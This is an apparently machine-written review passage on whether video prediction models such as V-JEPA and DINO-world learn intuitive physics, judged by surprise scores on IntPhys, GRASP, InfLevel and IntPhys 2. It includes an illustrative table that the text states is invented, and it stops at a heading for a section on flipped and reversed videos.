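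In one pair of clips from IntPhys, the oldest of the three benchmarks in the study, two objects stand on the ground. A screen rises until it hides them both, then comes down. In the possible clip both objects are still there, and in the impossible clip only one is. V-JEPA processes 7.5 frames from each second of video in windows of 16 frames, so each window covers about 2.1 seconds.

The clips are identical until the screen comes down, and so are their scores. The most useful windows begin while the objects are visible and end after they should have reappeared. There the predictor has information about two objects, but in the impossible clip the target encoder receives frames with one, and the error should rise. If the window begins when the screen is already up, nothing in the context shows how many objects there were. A screen that stays up for longer than the window therefore defeats the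 method. The following scores are invented, but on the scale of the real ones:

| Clip | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.57 |
| Impossible | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.568 | 0.60 |

The impossible clip has the higher average, so the model passes. The gap in the actual results is about this small. On the object permanence pairs, impossible clips scored 0.0078 higher on average, while the possible clips' scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 across scenes. Without matched pairs, differences between scenes would hide most of the effect. The maximum works better for judging a video on its own because it reflects the most surprising moment and depends less on how busy the rest of the scene is.

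Some physically possible events are also hard to predict, such as a new object entering the picture. On IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues therefore calculate the prediction error from each starting frame with several context lengths and keep the lowest error. With a longer context, the object may already be in view when the prediction begins.

### The three benchmarks

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) introduces IntPhys, a benchmark of clips made with a game engine. The clips test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity (objects do not jump from place to place), and they come in sets of four. For permanence, each set combines two beginnings (one object or two) with two endings (one object or two), which gives two possible clips and two impossible ones. Together, the two possible clips contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so a model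 that rates each frame separately cannot beat chance on the set as a whole.

The violation happens in plain view in half of the scenarios and behind a screen in the other half. Riochet and colleagues trained their own networks to predict the outlines of objects, using 15,000 physically possible videos from the same simulator. In the object permanence test, one network's error rate was 7% to 9% when an object vanished in view and about 50%, which is chance level, when it vanished behind a screen.

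*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) covers more of physics, with 16 tests based on infant experiments, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible simulated videos. Besides permanence and continuity, the tests cover gravity, support, solidity, inertia, collisions, and unexpected changes of colour or shape. The benchmark was meant for chatbots, which had to judge one video at a time. People were right about 80% of the time, while the chatbots did no better than chance. The videos were not designed to be compared in pairs, so some pairs differ in irrelevant ways. Garrido and colleagues found that even untrained networks could sometimes exploit these differences.

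InfLevel tests permanence, gravity and solidity using real-world videos, about 4,000 in the part used here. For the gravity and solidity tests, the viewer must first watch a separate clip that shows what the containers are like, for example whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA's window on this benchmark lasts about five seconds and does not include that clip, so the model lacks the information it needs to solve either test.

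### Overall scores

| Benchmark | V-JEPA, correct pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 98% | 95–99% |
| GRASP | 66% | 64–68% |
| InfLevel | 62% | 60–63% |

Garrido and colleagues also tested V-JEPA networks with random weights, which scored near chance, at 51% to 52% on the IntPhys properties. The other models were VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two chatbots that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models did only slightly better than the untrained networks. Only the trained V-JEPA clearly beat the untrained networks on all three benchmarks.

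The 98% comes from a public set of about 360 videos. On the private IntPhys test set, with 3,600 videos per property, the model was wrong on fewer than 0.3% of pairs, so the small sample did not inflate the result.

The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is weaker evidence that predicting features is what matters, because the two models also learned from different videos. Bardes and colleagues had run a more controlled comparison, though without impossible videos, in which they trained one network to predict features and another to predict pixels, using the same clips and masking. With the encoders frozen, the network that predicted features scored 5.1 points higher on Kinetics but only 0.2 points higher on Something-Something. If the objective does explain the advantage on physics, that advantage does not show up on Something-Something, which depends more on motion than Kinetics does.

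The chatbots took a different test, in which they received both videos and had to name the impossible one. Gemini declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, which counted as errors, and Qwen2-VL often gave the two answers nearly equal probability. A chatbot could fail in these ways even if its vision encoder contained the relevant information. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are also weak evidence of what current chatbots can do.

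### Which properties V-JEPA handles

To break the results down by property, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA on HowTo100M alone. They trained it five times from different random starting points and compared the results with those of 20 untrained networks.

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
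| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA did not significantly beat the untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. The same was true of gravity and solidity on InfLevel, where the missing introductory clip is enough to explain the failure.

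The IntPhys scores varied between the five runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. The narrow confidence interval around the main model's 98% does not account for variation between runs. Jassim and colleagues list only one GRASP test each for support and collisions, so V-JEPA's 98.1% on support means that it recognised one kind of scene, in many colours and from many angles.

Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate is the main reason for the failures on collisions. On GRASP the model receives five frames a second. A ball moving at 64 pixels a second travels about 13 pixels between frames, nearly the width of a patch, so the moment of contact can easily fall between them. The model then has to distinguish a ball that was struck but didn't move from one that was narrowly missed. The researchers also suggest that objects seldom collide in the training videos, or that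 a model may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. Neither the frame rate nor the rarity of collisions obviously explains the failure on colour, since a ball that changes from red to blue remains blue in every later frame.

Scores on InfLevel can also rise for the wrong reason. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the gravity and solidity videos as if every container were ordinary, which made the introductory clip unnecessary. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of the untrained networks. In the impossible gravity videos, an object now fell through a cup and bounced on the table, while in the possible ones nothing moved after the drop. A bouncing object is harder to predict than a motionless scene, whether or not the bounce is physically possible.

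### Comparison with people

Garrido and colleagues report that their main V-JEPA model equals or exceeds human performance on every IntPhys property. The human figures come from Riochet and colleagues, who paid 540 online workers to each rate 40 videos on a scale from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The workers knew that some videos showed impossible events, but not what kind.

The fairest comparison with people uses single videos, because that is what they saw. The error rate below is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible video looks more plausible than a randomly chosen possible one, so guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA's figures use the maximum surprise in each video.

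| Property | V-JEPA, in view | People, in view | V-JEPA, behind a screen | People, behind a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 8% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | 12% | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| Continuity | 8% | 28% | 44% | 47% |

V-JEPA's lead over people comes almost entirely from violations in plain view. Riochet and colleagues attribute many human errors to the limits of attention, and adults who miss a vanishing object in a seven-minute online job almost certainly know that objects persist. When the violation happens behind a screen, the model has to remember something about an object it cannot see. Its errors there are about as frequent as people's and far more frequent than one would expect from the 98%. Using average surprise lowers the 44% for continuity to 31% but raises the other two figures to about 39%.

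The smaller V-JEPA detects hidden violations much more accurately when it can compare two versions of the same scene. Using average surprise to compare them, it was wrong in at most 3.5% of pairs with a hidden violation. On single videos, its error rate for hidden violations was between 39% and 49%, depending on the property and the measure. The prediction error evidently reflects the missing object, but too weakly to identify an impossible event reliably without a nearly identical possible one for comparison.

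### What the model needs to learn from

Garrido and colleagues next varied the training to find out which parts of it the IntPhys result depends on.

The way of hiding patches made little difference. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by about 5 points, although a similar change had lowered scores on ordinary video classification by about 20 points. Another version also hid the last quarter of every clip, which trained the model to predict the future. This is closer to what the test requires, yet the model did slightly worse. Model size mattered somewhat more, but even a model with 115 million parameters was right more than 85% of the time.

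The choice of videos had a larger effect. Of the three collections, HowTo100M gave the best results, and Kinetics gave results above chance. A model trained only on Something-Something performed almost at chance. This is striking because researchers use Something-Something to test whether models register motion, and Bardes and colleagues had found that including it in the training data improves scores on that test. Training can evidently help a model tell pushing from pulling without teaching it that objects persist.

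HowTo100M is also much larger, with about 15 years of video against three months for the other two collections combined. Garrido and colleagues therefore trained on random samples of it. With 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, the model was still more than 70% accurate on each IntPhys property. Something-Something is larger than that sample, at about 168 hours, so size alone cannot explain the poor result from training on it. Its clips are short and mostly show a single simple action, but the experiments do not identify which feature is responsible.

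The model trained on 128 hours of video still received a lot of training. Garrido and colleagues fixed the total at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the model went through each hour about 2,000 times.

They also compared two ways of shrinking the collection: keeping a fraction of the videos whole, or keeping a short piece from the middle of every video. For the same number of hours, keeping whole videos tended to work better. This method preserves more of the different movements within each scene but includes fewer scenes. The model still did well with 2% of every video, about eight seconds each. The advantage of whole videos is modest evidence that varied motion matters more for these tests than the varied scenery that a large photograph collection mainly offers.

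### What the study can show about still images

The main comparisons include untrained networks and models that had learned from at least some video (V-JEPA, VideoMAEv2 and both chatbots), but no model trained only on still images. The study therefore gives good evidence that training on video can be enough for a model to distinguish many possible events from impossible ones, but no evidence that training on still images is not enough.

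V-JEPA's encoder and predictor were also trained together, so its success does not show which of them needed to learn from video. Informative controls would include a V-JEPA trained on the same clips with their frames shuffled and a predictor trained on a frozen image encoder.

The way context length was chosen also raises the scores. For each model and property on GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths on the test videos themselves and reported the best result. On a test with 128 pairs, even random guessing would average about 55% if the best of five independent rounds were reported, which is close to what the untrained networks scored on much of GRASP. Every model had the same advantage, so the fair baseline is the untrained score rather than 50%, and V-JEPA's 62.0% on inertia looks less impressive against it.

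Garrido and colleagues defend choosing the context length separately for each property as a way to measure whether a model has the necessary information. They also tested a single context length for all properties, since nobody tells an infant which property an experiment is about. Using two frames throughout lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly. The IntPhys result doesn't depend on this choice, because there they keep the lowest error instead.

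Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 partly because V-JEPA had saturated the original IntPhys, which now has little room to separate good models.

### The claim about innate knowledge

Many developmental psychologists hold that humans are born with, or develop very early, specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents, which they call core knowledge. Earlier computer models of intuitive physics often built in something similar, such as a list of objects with positions in three dimensions. V-JEPA has no built-in representation of objects, and Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics through general learning, without hardwired core knowledge.

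The results support this for machines, and only for permanence, continuity and shape. They are much weaker evidence about humans, because a machine's ability to learn something does not show that infants have to learn it. The order of difficulty also appears to differ between V-JEPA and infants. In the timeline Riochet and colleagues compile from infant studies, babies expect hidden objects to persist at two to four months, understand collisions at eight to ten months, and expect shapes to stay constant at ten to twelve months. V-JEPA does about equally well on permanence and shape but fails on collisions. It also does not significantly beat an untrained network on solidity, a standard subject of the infant research behind the core knowledge hypothesis.

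Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time and cannot take actions into account in its predictions. They suggest training on video that resembles what infants see. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* reports such an experiment, using recordings of part of one child's visual experience.

### V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1

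*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) kept the same training objective and enlarged almost everything else. The training set grew from 2 million to 22 million samples, including over a million hours of video, and the encoder grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters. Training ran for nearly three times as many steps, and its final phase used higher resolution and clips of up to 64 frames. These changes raised average accuracy on six classification tasks by 4 points, to 88.2%. The larger dataset accounted for 1 of those points, mostly from gains on tasks that depend on appearance. Assran and colleagues also built a chatbot and a robot controller on V-JEPA 2.

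The training set for V-JEPA 2 now included a million photographs, each repeated 16 times to make a motionless clip. The model was therefore not trained only on video, although most of its training samples were videos.

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, addressed a weakness in the encoder's features for individual patches. They tested these features with segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category such as "wall" or "car". With a single layer trained on frozen features, V-JEPA 2 scored 24.4 out of 100 and DINOv3 scored 54.8. They suspected that the cause was the loss, which measured errors only on hidden patches. The features of a visible patch therefore did not have to describe that patch and could instead store information about the whole scene.

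They therefore also measured the error on visible patches, giving more weight to those near a hidden area. They later applied the loss at several depths of the encoder as well as at its output. The table shows their changes in order, each added to the ones above it.

| Change | Actions (Something-Something) | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 method, 300 million parameters | 72.8 | 22.2 | 0.682 |
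| Loss on visible patches | 62.5 | 33.8 | 0.474 |
| Loss at several depths | 72.1 | 38.6 | 0.463 |
| 142 million photographs, new mix of videos | 72.6 | 40.8 | 0.418 |
| Separate input layers for images and video | 72.6 | 41.4 | 0.415 |
| 2 billion parameters | 76.1 | 47.1 | 0.365 |
| Longer clips and higher resolution | 77.7 | 47.9 | 0.307 |

The second row shows that describing each place accurately conflicted directly with recognising actions. Applying the loss at several network depths largely resolved this conflict. The finished model estimates depth about as well as DINOv3, whose error is 0.309, but still trails it on segmentation.

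V-JEPA 2.1 also learns from the 142 million photographs used to train DINOv2. In the main phase of training, each step uses 2,304 photographs and 128 video clips of 16 frames each, or 2,048 frames, so more than half of the images the model processes are photographs. A comparison between V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3 is therefore no longer a comparison between learning from video and learning from photographs.

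## A video-trained predictor on still-image features

Five months after Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA study, another team at Meta, which also included LeCun, published *Back to the Features* (Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025). They froze an encoder trained on still images and trained only a predictor on video. Their model, DINO-world, did about as well as V-JEPA on the same three benchmarks. Features learned from still images can therefore support physical expectations if another part of the system learns from video how things change.

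DINO-world's predictor learned only to forecast, using unlabelled video, and had no training on the physics tests. In contrast, the temporal modules that Orlova and colleagues added to DINOv3 learned from labelled video for each task.

### How DINO-world learns

The encoder is a small version of DINOv2. It processes every frame separately and describes a frame of 224 by 224 pixels as 256 patches, with 768 numbers for each. Only the predictor combines frames, so whatever the system learns about time has to be there. It has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from about 66 million web videos, each 5 to 60 seconds long. One training step goes as follows:

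1. The program picks eight frames from a video, and the frozen encoder computes their features.
2. For every patch in a later frame, the predictor receives a query that contains only the patch's position and its time in seconds.
3. Over 40 layers, the query gathers information from the patches of all earlier frames. The program blocks access to the target frame and everything after it.
4. The predictor outputs 768 numbers, and the program compares them with the encoder's features for the actual patch.

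Each frame after the first serves as a target, so one clip yields 7 × 256 = 1,792 predictions. Training minimises

$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \sum_{i,j} \ell\big(P_\theta(x_{1:t}, \tau_{1:t}, (\tau_{t+1}, i, j)) - x_{t+1,i,j}\big)$

Here $x_{1:t}$ are the features of the frames so far, $\tau$ their times, $(i,j)$ the position of the patch and $P_\theta$ the predictor. The function $\ell$ is the "smooth L1" loss. For a difference $d$ in one of the 768 numbers, it is $d^2/0.2$ if $|d| < 0.1$, and $|d| - 0.05$ otherwise. A difference of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.25, and a difference of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.002. Because the encoder never changes, the method needs no safeguard against collapse.

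The program trains the predictor on eight frames of a video, separated by seven time gaps drawn at random from a fixed range, with every length equally likely. If the first three gaps are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25 seconds, it takes the frames closest to 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75 seconds after a random starting point. Consecutive frames would teach the predictor little about longer intervals. In a video with 30 frames a second, a ball moving at 64 pixels a second shifts only about 2 pixels between frames, so predicting no change would be nearly right. The predictor receives the actual times, so it can learn from videos with different frame rates, and users can request a prediction for any future moment.

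### Forecasts compared with a copied frame

DINO-world predicts features rather than images, so Baldassarre and colleagues evaluated its forecasts through segmentation. They trained a single layer to label the objects in present frames from DINOv2's features, then applied that layer to the features DINO-world predicted for a future frame. The simplest baseline copies the features of the last observed frame, as if nothing had moved.

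They also compared DINO-world with an earlier model from *DINO-Foresight* (Karypidis, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, 2024), a smaller predictor trained on frozen DINOv2 features using only driving videos. In the table, Cityscapes contains driving videos and VSPW contains a wide range of scenes. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, out of 100.

| Source of the features | Cityscapes, 0.2 s ahead | Cityscapes, 0.5 s | VSPW, 0.2 s | VSPW, 0.5 s |
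|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual future frame (DINOv2) | 68.6 | 68.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Copy of the last frame | 53.2 | 39.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 |
| DINO-world | 64.7 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| DINO-Foresight | 64.5 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 37.7 |
| Cosmos, a 12-billion-parameter video generator | 55.6 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 40.7 |
| V-JEPA, larger version | 13.3 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

On Cityscapes, copying loses 15.4 points at 0.2 seconds and 28.9 at half a second. DINO-world loses 3.9 and 13.5 points, avoiding about three quarters of the loss at the shorter interval and about half at the longer one. DINO-Foresight, which was trained only on driving, is slightly better than DINO-world on driving at half a second but worse than copying on varied scenes.

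V-JEPA's forecasts are far worse than a copied frame, partly because its encoder gives poor segmentation even for present frames (49.7 on Cityscapes). Its predictor has only 22 million parameters and was built to train the encoder, as Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge. Yet the same predictor produces the surprise scores that distinguish possible from impossible videos. A model can evidently pass those tests without accurate forecasts, because its error only has to be slightly larger on the impossible clip than on the possible one.

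All of DINO-world's forecasts became inaccurate as the interval approached one second, and the predicted features became blurry. Predicting the target frame in one step worked better over short intervals, and going through intermediate frames worked better over long ones, but neither method prevented the loss of accuracy.

Part of the cause is that DINO-world predicts only one future, which leads to the averaging that Dawid and LeCun describe. The model in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) turns random noise into one possible set of future DINOv3 features. Repeated runs can give different futures, such as a car braking in one and continuing in another. In driving scenes up to 1.2 seconds ahead, the model did better than single-answer predictors, although the detection score counts only the best of several attempts. *VFMF*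 (2025) also samples possible futures instead of predicting one, and *Future Dynamic 3D Reconstruction* (2026) reports strong forecasts of three-dimensional scenes 2 seconds ahead. Later models built on frozen features have therefore gone beyond DINO-world's one-second limit.

### Scores on impossible videos

Baldassarre and colleagues then compared surprise scores on the three physics benchmarks.

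| Model | Encoder learned from | Predictor's parameters | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-world | Photographs | 1.1 billion | 91.3 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| DINO-Foresight | Photographs | 193 million | 87.8 | 64.9 | 62.8 |
| V-JEPA, larger version | Video | 22 million | 89.4 | 73.0 | 59.9 |
| V-JEPA, smaller version | Video | 22 million | 92.2 | 67.0 | 58.9 |

DINO-world's small lead over the larger V-JEPA is weak evidence that image features are better. On IntPhys, the lead comes almost entirely from object permanence (83.3% against 78.3%). If Baldassarre and colleagues used the same public set of about 360 videos as Garrido and colleagues, that gap is about three pairs of clips. Other differences between models can have larger effects. When Li and colleagues trained two sizes of V-JEPA 2 on the same videos, the smaller one scored 96.9% on IntPhys and the larger one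 88.5%.

The V-JEPA scores also differ from those Garrido and colleagues reported for their main model. Baldassarre and colleagues write that they followed the same protocol, but they do not explain the difference. Details such as context length could be responsible, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

Some of DINO-world's individual results are far from its averages. It scored 0% on GRASP's collision test, giving the possible clip the higher surprise score in every pair. A plausible reason is that a ball that stays still after being hit, although impossible, is easier to predict than one that rolls away. On InfLevel, DINO-world was right on 88.5% of the pairs about continued existence but only 51% of those about gravity and solidity, where V-JEPA was also near chance.

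Baldassarre and colleagues treat the tests as "a sanity check rather than a benchmark". They point out that the videos look very different from the training data and that judging them can require a long context. A version of Cosmos with 4 billion parameters, for example, scored 99.5% on IntPhys but only 44.8% on InfLevel. A surprise score can also respond to things other than physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found that changing colours alone raised the error of several models, including one built on frozen DINOv2 features.

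These problems make the exact ranking unreliable, but they affect V-JEPA too. The evidence that V-JEPA has physical expectations also supports the same conclusion about a system with an image-trained encoder.

### What the predictor needs from video

Baldassarre and colleagues changed one part of DINO-world at a time. The models in this table had a shorter training run than the final model, and the segmentation scores are for predictions half a second ahead.

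| Version | IntPhys | Cityscapes | VSPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (1.1 billion parameters, 66 million videos, DINOv2) | 90.6 | 53.2 | 46.8 |
| Predictor with 304 million parameters | 89.1 | 51.9 | 46.4 |
| Predictor with 86 million parameters | 84.9 | 47.7 | 45.4 |
| Trained on Something-Something only | 79.3 | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| Trained on Cityscapes only | 66.7 | 45.6 | 23.1 |
| SigLIP 2 as encoder | 80.7 | 50.5 | 41.0 |
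| Image-compression network as encoder | – | 13.0 | 1.5 |

Larger predictors do better, but the training videos matter more. Even for forecasting Cityscapes scenes, training on the varied web collection works better than training on Cityscapes. Baldassarre and colleagues conclude that large and diverse video data is crucial. However, both narrow datasets are far smaller than the web collection (Cityscapes contains only about an hour and a half of video), so the advantage could come from variety, quantity or both.

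DINO-Foresight's results complicate that conclusion. It was also trained on Cityscapes with the same frozen encoder, yet it scored 87.8% on IntPhys, 21 points more than DINO-world's predictor trained on that dataset. DINO-Foresight uses features from four layers of DINOv2 instead of one, and its predictor is less than a fifth the size of DINO-world's, which has 1.1 billion parameters and may be too large for so little video. Narrow video can evidently be enough for a good IntPhys score, though DINO-Foresight scored 11 points below DINO-world on GRASP.

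The 79.3% for Something-Something is also higher than V-JEPA's result would suggest, since V-JEPA scored close to chance after training on that dataset alone. This is probably because DINOv2's features already represent objects well, so a limited set of videos is enough for the predictor to learn how they change, while V-JEPA had to learn both from the same clips. The comparison is tentative because the two models were tested differently.

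Baldassarre and colleagues compared their model with a system that copies the last frame in the forecasting tests, but left this useful control out of the physics tests. Such a system's error would also jump when an object vanishes in plain view, because the features change abruptly. Some of the 66.7% for the Cityscapes version may come from such jumps rather than from anything it learned about objects. Copying is less likely to account for a score above 90%, because half of the IntPhys scenarios hide the violation behind a screen.

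The choice of encoder matters about as much as the choice of video. With features from SigLIP 2, which learned from captioned photographs, the predictor scored 10 points lower on IntPhys than with features from DINOv2. Karypidis and colleagues trained predictors on features from DINOv2, from a model that matches pictures with captions, and from one that outlines objects. When forecasting half a second ahead, each predictor recovered about half of the accuracy lost by copying, so the final scores mostly reflected how well the encoder described the actual frame. With features from an image-compression network, the forecasts were worse than copying. Such features can still work in other systems, since Cosmos also predicts compressed images and has the highest IntPhys score.

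Baldassarre and colleagues also tested whether forecasting helps with acting, by adding actions as an input and using the model to plan in three simple simulated environments. The planner predicts the outcomes of 300 action sequences, keeps the 10 that end closest to a picture of the goal, and generates new sequences near those, for 30 rounds. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, a predictor trained from scratch succeeded 46.9% of the time, and one first trained on the web videos succeeded 59.4% of the time. When only the new layers for actions could change, the pretrained predictor succeeded 49.4% of the time, so most of the benefit of pretraining on video appeared only when the rest of the predictor could also adapt to the task.

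### Whether a video-trained encoder would do better

DINO-world shows that an image-trained encoder can be enough, but Baldassarre and colleagues did not test their predictor with a video-trained encoder. Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues (2023) had made that kind of comparison two years earlier in *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation*. They trained small recurrent predictors on several frozen encoders, using simulated scenes of objects falling, rolling and colliding. They then compared the systems with monkeys playing a version of Pong in which the ball passes behind a screen before it reaches the paddle.

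Each system received the visible part of the ball's path and predicted onwards while the ball was hidden. Nayebi and colleagues fitted a linear formula to estimate the activity of 1,889 units in the monkeys' frontal cortex from each system's internal values. The score is the correlation between estimated and actual activity, as a percentage. Systems with image encoders, including DINOv2, scored at most 30%. Two encoders that the researchers classed as video models, VC-1 and R3M, scored 46% to 49% with a predictor, but only 19% and 25% without one. Estimates from the ball's true position scored 51%.

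VC-1 is an image-trained model because it learned by filling in hidden parts of single frames. The frames came from first-person videos, but VC-1 never received them in order. Its advantage over DINOv2 must therefore come from something other than learning from ordered video, such as what the frames showed or how the model learned from them. Training on ordered video also did not guarantee a high score. VIP, which has the same network design as R3M and learned from the same video collection, scored at most 18%.

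In Nayebi and colleagues' second test, people judged whether two objects in a simulated scene would touch, and were right 74% of the time. The best systems, which had learned to predict pixels, reached 61% to 63%. Among the systems with frozen encoders, neither the choice of encoder nor the addition of a predictor made much difference.

Walker, Vélez and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for video-trained encoders in *Frozen Forecasting*, which compares nine frozen models under similar conditions. For most of the models, they trained the same kind of diffusion module to generate the features of the next 12 frames from those of the first 4. Readouts then turned the features into pixels, depth, point positions and object boxes. The video-trained models consistently did better than the two image-trained ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

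This result shows a real disadvantage of image features, but not necessarily in learning dynamics. Walker and colleagues found that forecasts were generally better for encoders that also did well on the frames they received. Carreira and colleagues showed that image encoders with only a readout are poor at point tracking, so even a perfect forecast of their features would score low on that task. The order can be reversed in robot manipulation, where *DUET-DINO* (2026) reports that predictors built on DINOv3 outperform those built on V-JEPA 2.

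Li et al. instead used frozen features as training targets. In their method, SALT, they train a first encoder, the teacher, by pixel reconstruction and then freeze it. A new encoder, the student, learns from video to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches. In one experiment, they varied the teacher's training data and trained every student on the same 3.6 million videos.

| Teacher learned from | Teacher's accuracy on Something-Something | Student's accuracy |
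|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 39.3% | 66.5% |
| 3.6 million videos | 66.2% | 70.9% |

The student trained to predict the photograph-trained teacher's features gained 27 points. That teacher had very little ability to recognise these actions, so most of the gain must come from the student's own training on video. Using a video-trained teacher instead added another 4.4 points.

SALT students also scored up to 95.8% on IntPhys, but only 58% on GRASP and InfLevel. Li et al. ran these tests only on students of video-trained teachers, so the results do not show whether a student of a photograph-trained teacher could do as well.

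## Whether prediction error measures physical understanding

V-JEPA's and DINO-world's success on impossible videos depends on the surprise score and on matched pairs of clips, which are meant to cancel out other causes of prediction error. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that pairing does this less reliably than V-JEPA's 98% on the original IntPhys implies.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2 in June 2025. Its 1,416 videos last about ten seconds each and were made with Unreal Engine, software for building video games. They test permanence, continuity, solidity (objects do not pass through one another) and immutability (objects keep their shape and appearance). The main set has 1,012 videos in 253 groups of four, built like the silver-ball example, so each outcome is possible in one scene and impossible in the other. Another 344 videos form a held-out set, and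 researchers can score a model on it only by submitting answers to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*. The remaining 60 are simple videos for adjusting a model's settings.

The original IntPhys shows half of its violations in plain view. In IntPhys 2, something always blocks the view for a while, so a model can rarely rely on the abrupt change of an object vanishing on screen. A cloth, a rotating cup or a hot-air balloon may cover the object, or the camera may move behind a wall and come back. The scenes have realistic light and shadow, and the hardest ones contain everyday objects such as suitcases. Objects also tend to stay hidden longer than in IntPhys, GRASP or InfLevel.

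For comparison, three people rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority judgment was used as the human answer. They had first watched ten ordinary clips from the same simulator. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| Model or viewer | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
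| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (chatbot) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o (chatbot) | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The table understates the gap between people and the four predictive models. People judged one video at a time, while those models only had to produce a larger error on the impossible clip of each pair. For most models, the main-set score is also the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. On the held-out set, where each model had one run, V-JEPA 2 was right on 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

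Even the best of these predictive models performs far worse than people, despite large-scale video training. The results do not show whether that training helped, because none of the models has an encoder trained only on photographs.

Memory is part of the problem. V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at 6 frames a second, which is less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues say most of the clips can't be solved with a window that short. They also tried a much longer window on one simple scene, giving V-JEPA 20 frames of context spaced ten frames apart. The prediction error fell while only the screen was moving and rose when a ball entered and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible clips than in the possible ones. They conclude that looking back almost 200 frames was too difficult for the model, even though the ball was within its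 context.

A short window can't fully explain the low scores, because V-JEPA 2 did best with an eight-second window (48 frames at 6 frames a second), which covers most of a clip. Camera movement doesn't explain them either. Both V-JEPA models did slightly better with a moving camera than with a fixed one.

### Scores in 2026

Models have made little progress on this benchmark since then. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added a small memory component to a frozen V-JEPA 2 to help it use earlier frames. The component stores features from the early, middle and recent parts of the context and passes a selection of them to the predictor. Accuracy on the main set rose from 52.6% to 54.4%, a gain of nine pairs out of 506. It rose much more for immutability with a fixed camera, from 46% to 63%, but that category has only 52 pairs. The component stores nothing from outside the context window,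 so the experiment tests how well V-JEPA 2 uses early frames, not whether a longer memory would help.

*PhiZero* (2026) describes a model that converts each four-second clip into 256 learned symbols for how the scene changes. Given a pair of videos, the model picks the one whose symbols it assigns a higher probability. Its 56.3% on IntPhys 2 is the highest score in the paper's comparison, but the paper omits V-JEPA 2's 57.5% from the year before.

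Chatbots do no better when they have to answer directly. *PhysMRV* (2026) reports scores of 48% to 50% for four open models, including Qwen3-VL. Giving the models a written description of the scene and the rules behind similar events raised the best score to 54.0%. The models received only one frame per second, though, so a brief violation could easily fall between frames.

Larger commercial models may do better. *WorldPhy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 66.8% and 71.1% accurate, respectively, at judging whether videos of robots are physically plausible. These figures are not comparable with the IntPhys 2 scores, because the two tests use different videos and questions and the correct answers do not seem to be evenly split.

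Scores on the older benchmarks also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos scored about 85% on IntPhys when they measured its error on compressed features, but scored at chance when they measured it on pixels. Baldassarre and colleagues had reported 99.5% for a Cosmos model of the same size. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, compared with the 66% reported earlier. The later test used a fixed context of two frames, but that choice had lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly in the earlier work. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, perhaps the version of the model or a detail of the scoring.

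### Flipped and reversed videos

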